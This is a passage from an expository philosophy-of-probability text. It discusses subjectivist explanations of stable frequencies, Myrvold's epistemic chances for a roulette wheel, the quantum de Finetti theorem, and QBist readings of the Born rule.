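The subjectivist's theorems about merging explain why people agree, but not why the frequency is stable. The limit on the gap between Olga and Enzo holds for every possible series of tosses, including the doubling machine's, whose frequency swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. As it swung, their opinions would change together, staying within 0.01 of each other after the first 2,000 tosses.

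Enzo's certainty from the start that the frequency would settle doesn't explain why it settles either, because a person can expect something without having any idea why it happens.

A subjectivist can instead look for the explanation in ordinary facts. *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) points out that someone who thinks probabilities are subjective can still believe in objective facts and laws, and use probabilities where her knowledge of them is incomplete. It also observes that chaotic systems pass all the statistical tests for randomness even though they are deterministic. So irregular outcomes with a stable frequency don't by themselves show that anything happened by chance.

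The frequency of white draws from a Pólya urn also settles, and observers who started with different opinions will come to agree on its value, even though the urn had no chance of that size at the start. But a second such urn would probably settle at a different value, with only about a 2% probability of settling within 0.01 of the first. Samples of radium-227 keep showing the same frequency of decay. This seems to be the realist's best evidence, because it suggests that the frequency depends on something the samples have in common.

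One can fairly question how much a chance explains. If each atom's chance of decaying within a certain time is 1/2, then a frequency near 1/2 in a large sample has a very high chance, and the realist has to accept that high chance as an explanation of why the frequency occurred. Still, she traces the behaviour of many samples to one property of a nucleus, which physicists can connect with other properties. For example, they can relate the half-life of nuclei that emit alpha particles to the energy of the particles. A subjectivist who wants to do as well needs to find other facts that produce the frequency, as we can for a roulette wheel.

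### The croupier's push

In the late nineteenth century, Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré worked on what is now called the method of arbitrary functions. Jeremy Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) introduces it with Poincaré's example of a wheel with alternating red and black arcs. As the number of arcs grows, the probability that the wheel stops on red approaches 1/2, regardless of how it spins and slows down.

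Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, gives a version with an explicit limit on the error. A wheel with n equal sectors turns without friction from a known starting position, and after T seconds someone notes the colour at a fixed pointer. If your credences about the initial speed have a density with total variation V, then

|Cr(red) − 1/2| ≤ πV/(2nT).

The total variation V of the density is the combined height of all the rises and falls in its graph. If the graph has a single peak, V is twice the height of the peak.

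*Review of Myrvold Beyond Chance and Credence* describes Alice and Bob, who disagree about how hard the croupier pushes the wheel. Suppose, for example, that the wheel has 36 sectors and turns for 20 seconds. Alice spreads her credence evenly over speeds from 4 to 6 radians per second, and Bob spreads his evenly over speeds from 8 to 8.5.

| | Speeds considered possible | V | Credence in red |
|---|---|---|---|
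| Alice | 4 to 6 | 1 | Between 0.497 and 0.503 |
| Bob | 8 to 8.5 | 4 | Between 0.491 and 0.509 |

Each is certain that the other is wrong about the push, yet they have almost the same credence in red. An extra 0.009 radians per second brings the next sector to the pointer, so Alice's range of speeds contains about 229 narrow bands that alternately give red and black, and Bob's contains about 57. Alice could strongly favour red only if she thought the speeds in one band much more likely than those in the next. Someone who knew the speed to within a thousandth of a radian per second could usually predict the colour, and for her the formula sets no useful limit.

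So the functions are not quite arbitrary. Any density with finite total variation works if we imagine the wheel turning for long enough, but a real wheel has a fixed number of sectors and a real spin ends. Myrvold therefore considers only the credences about the wheel's initial state that a reasonable person could have, given her information. If the wheel's dynamics turn all of these into credences in red that are within some small tolerance of the same number, he calls that number the epistemic chance of red. He had introduced this idea in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (2010), building on a suggestion of Savage's.

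An epistemic chance can be unknown to everyone. If Alice doesn't know the dynamics, or can't do the calculation, she can still have credences about what an oracle who could do it would advise. She can revise them as she watches the wheel, just as a believer in chance revises her credences about a coin. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) describes epistemic chance as a hybrid, neither a plain credence nor an objective chance.

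The main application is to gases. Physics textbooks sometimes give equal probability to all the microscopic states of a gas with the same energy, because we know no reason to favour any of them, and their predictions turn out to be right. Myrvold compares this to alchemy, since ignorance can't produce knowledge by itself. He thinks the predictions are right because of the gas's dynamics. As a gas settles down, people with very different credences about its earlier state come to have nearly the same credences about the result of any feasible measurement.

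### What this adds to exchangeability

Enzo and Olga need many tosses before they agree, but Alice and Bob agree before the first spin. The method also connects their credence to the construction of the wheel. If the red sectors were twice as wide as the black ones, similar reasoning would give a credence of 2/3 in red. Somebody who didn't know the widths could have Enzo's credences about the colours, and her θ would be the share of the wheel that is red, which she could check with a ruler. So De Finetti's contrast between the urn and the coin would largely disappear.

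The method can also give a reason for the symmetry. Suppose Alice's credences about the second push remain spread over many bands whatever she learns about the first. Her credence in red on the second spin is then close to 1/2 whatever the result of the first, so she will treat red then black and black then red as almost equally probable. She bases this opinion on what she knows about wheels and croupiers, without appealing to chance.

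*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) identifies two problems for the method. Its users must justify the density they start with, and they must do so without relying on probabilities, or they will have explained probabilities by probabilities. The second isn't a problem for a subjectivist as long as she isn't trying to explain credences by anything else. But she does face it when she tries to explain why the wheel actually lands on red about half the time, because Alice's uncertainty about the croupier's pushes doesn't make the pushes vary. If he could repeat one push exactly, from the same starting position, the wheel would land on red every time or black every time.

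De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method gives us only the kind of probability we put in. If we start with credences about speeds, we get credences about colours, and if we start with frequencies of speeds, we get frequencies of colours.

But this is enough to explain the wheel's behaviour without chances. The croupier's actual pushes are spread fairly smoothly over many bands, which is an ordinary fact about croupiers, and the mechanics of the wheel turn almost any such spread into roughly equal numbers of reds and blacks. This explains one frequency by another, but it works for a huge variety of croupiers, so it also explains why changing the croupier makes no difference.

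De Canson also denies that the dynamics make a credence of 1/2 objectively correct. Suppose Alice's credence that the push has one of the red-producing speeds is 1/2, but her credence that the wheel will show red is 1/3. She has two credences about one state of affairs because she doesn't realise that her two descriptions pick out the same thing. That is a mistake of a sort, but it doesn't depend on the dynamics, since someone could make it about numbered balls in an urn. This seems right, and it means that the numerologist can again coherently expect red, if his credences about the push favour exactly the speeds that give red. A subjectivist who wants only to explain why most people agree, and why the wheel behaves as it does, can accept this.

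### Unknown quantum states

Standard quantum mechanics has no counterpart to the croupier's push. Two nuclei of radium-227 can be alike in every respect that the theory describes, yet one may decay now and the other in an hour. However much we know, the theory gives only probabilities for when each will decay. Jenann Ismael writes in *On Chance, or Why I'm Only a Half Humean* that chances of this kind "purport to represent features of the physical world", and they apply to single events, such as the detection of one photon at one place.

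Physicists describe a particle by a quantum state. The Born rule, which the German physicist Max Born proposed in 1926, uses the state to give a probability for each result of any measurement. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001), in *Unknown Quantum States*, hold that quantum states, like probabilities, represent what somebody knows or believes, not how the world is. They face the same problem that de Finetti faced with unknown probabilities. Physicists constantly talk of unknown quantum states, which is puzzling if a state is what somebody knows.

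In quantum-state tomography, a device emits many particles, and an experimenter measures various properties of them to find out what state the device prepares. The experimenter doesn't know the state. Someone else might, but then we would have to imagine a person inside the device who knows it.

Caves and colleagues solve the problem as de Finetti did. They assume only that the experimenter sees no relevant difference between the particles. She assigns a joint state to any N of them, reordering the particles leaves it unchanged, and for any larger number she has a joint state with the same symmetry that agrees with it. By the quantum de Finetti theorem, which Robin Hudson and Graham Moody first proved in 1976, her joint state can then be written in exactly one way as

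ρ^(N) = ∫ P(ρ) ρ^⊗N dρ.

Here ρ is a possible state of one particle, and ρ^⊗N describes N particles, each independently in that state. P(ρ) plays the role of μ. The experimenter reasons as if the device kept preparing the same unknown state, although she started with a single joint state that she knew fully because it was her own opinion.

The new proof relies on de Finetti's original theorem. We choose a measurement whose outcome probabilities determine the state. For a particle whose spin can be up or down, such a measurement needs at least four possible results. If the experimenter imagines making this measurement on every particle, her credences about the results are exchangeable in the ordinary sense. De Finetti's theorem shows that these credences are a mixture, which we can translate back into quantum states.

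Suppose Sofia thinks that a device prepares either particles with spin up along the vertical or particles with spin up along the horizontal, and finds these equally likely. A particle with spin up along one of these directions has a probability of 1/2 of showing spin up when measured along the other. Her credence that the first particle will show vertical spin up is therefore 3/4. If it does, her credence that the device prepares vertical spin-up particles rises to 2/3. Her credence in vertical spin up for the next particle rises to 5/6, and her credence in horizontal spin up falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Unlike a coin toss, a measurement of one kind can thus change her expectations about a measurement of another kind.

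The results on agreement also apply to quantum states. Two experimenters will come to assign nearly the same state to further particles if they both regard the particles as exchangeable, both give some weight to states near the one the data favour, and make enough measurements of the right kinds. For Caves and colleagues, the purpose of tomography is to reach this agreement, not to uncover a state of nature.

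The theorem needs an endless supply of particles for much the same reason as before. Three particles can be in a joint state that stays the same under every reordering but cannot be extended to a fourth particle. These entangled particles correspond to Rosa's two balls. The theorem also fails in a version of quantum mechanics that uses real numbers instead of complex ones. So whether people can replace unknown states with exchangeable beliefs depends partly on the physics.

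### Are quantum states beliefs?

The theorem doesn't show that quantum states are beliefs, any more than de Finetti's showed that there are no chances. Caves and colleagues offer separate arguments for that view. Suppose that a man and a woman light years apart each have one of a pair of entangled particles. He measures his particle and at once assigns a new state to hers. If states are features of the world, her particle has changed, and we have to say when, although relativity gives no single answer to which distant events are simultaneous. This problem doesn't arise if states are beliefs, because only his beliefs have changed.

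Another argument opposes dividing quantum probabilities into objective ones and ones that express ignorance. Suppose a physicist's credence in vertical spin up is 3/4. She might be 75% sure that the particle's state is up and 25% sure that it is down. Or she might consider two tilted directions equally likely, each of which gives vertical spin up a probability of 3/4. On the first description, the objective probability is 1 or 0, and the 3/4 expresses her ignorance. On the second, 3/4 is itself the objective probability. With the right angle of tilt, the two descriptions give the same probabilities for every possible measurement, so Caves and colleagues conclude that the division is hopeless.

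This argument is weaker than it looks. Enzo's credences were the same whether the sealed box held a coin or a Pólya urn, but the box still held one or the other. Similarly, one device might really emit a mixture of ups and downs, and another a mixture of the two tilted states. We might be able to distinguish the devices by inspecting them, even though we can't do so by measuring the particles.

### The Born rule

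An obvious objection to reading quantum probabilities as beliefs is that the Born rule seems to provide a formula for the credence everyone should have about any measurement. Nobody has such a formula for a bent coin. If a particle has spin up along the horizontal, the probability of vertical spin up is 1/2, and a physicist whose credence is 0.9 has made a mistake.

QBists, who developed the view of Caves, Fuchs and Schack further, reply that the Born rule gives probabilities only when supplied with a quantum state, which they take to be itself a set of credences. The rule is therefore a requirement on how some of a person's credences fit with others. In *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, a dissertation that Fuchs supervised, Weiss (2026) develops this reply by rewriting the Born rule in terms of probabilities alone.

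The rewriting uses a reference measurement, one whose probabilities determine the state. For a particle's spin, a suitable one has four possible results, R₁ to R₄. If someone makes the reference measurement first and then measures vertical spin, her credence in spin up must obey the ordinary law of total probability,

Cr(up) = Σ Cr(up | Rᵢ) Cr(Rᵢ).

But she may skip the reference measurement. The ordinary law then doesn't apply, because none of the four results occurs. Quantum mechanics supplies a different rule,

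Cr(up) = Σ Cr(up | Rᵢ) [3 Cr(Rᵢ) − 1/2].

Suppose Sofia has credence 1/2 in R₁ and 1/6 in each of the other three results. She would be certain of spin up after R₁ and have credence 1/3 in it after any other result. If she makes the reference measurement first, her credence in spin up should be 1/2 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/3), or 2/3. If she skips it, the numbers in square brackets are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so she should be certain of spin up.

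Tommaso has credence 1/4 in each of the four results and agrees with Sofia about what would follow each of them. By the same rule, his credence in spin up should be 1/2. Both obey the Born rule, which gives no reason to prefer either of them. But it excludes some opinions that de Finetti would have allowed. Someone with credence 0.7 in R₁ and 0.1 in each of the others would need a credence of 1.4 in spin up, which is impossible.

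So QBists can explain what the physicist with credence 0.9 has done wrong. If she assigns the state with horizontal spin up, her credences don't fit together. If she assigns some other state, she has broken no rule, though her colleagues will think she has misjudged the device. This is a good answer to the objection as it stands, and close to what de Finetti said about the rules of probability.

It still leaves something objective. A bookmaker's argument can show that Sofia must obey the law of total probability when one of the four results is sure to occur, but it doesn't establish the second rule by itself. Weiss derives the general form of that rule by assuming that reference measurements exist even though particles have no definite properties before they are measured, and then looks for further principles that lead to quantum mechanics. Whether the world is like that doesn't depend on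 anyone's credences. QBists accept this, and they think quantum mechanics is good advice for everyone because of the kind of world we all live in. De Finetti recognised no universal requirement except coherence, so he would have had to decide whether a rule that physicists learned from experiments could count as part of it.

QBists find it harder to answer the realist's question of why about half the atoms in every large sample of radium-227 decay within the same period. They can say that a physicist who calculates a half-life is working out some of her credences from others, and that laboratories agree because they have merged their opinions, but this leaves the regularity itself unexplained. Weiss describes a measurement result as the world's free response to what someone does, but that doesn't explain why free responses should have such a steady frequency. QBists can't appeal to hidden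 differences between the atoms either, because they think there are none.

A subjectivist who isn't a QBist could instead adopt pilot-wave theory, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and their initial positions determine when each nucleus decays. Nobody can know those positions precisely enough to predict the decay, so they play the same role as the croupier's push. The subjectivist would have to assume that the actual positions are suitably spread out, as she did with the pushes. She would also have to accept a theory that many physicists reject, even though the same evidence supports quantum mechanics without hidden positions.
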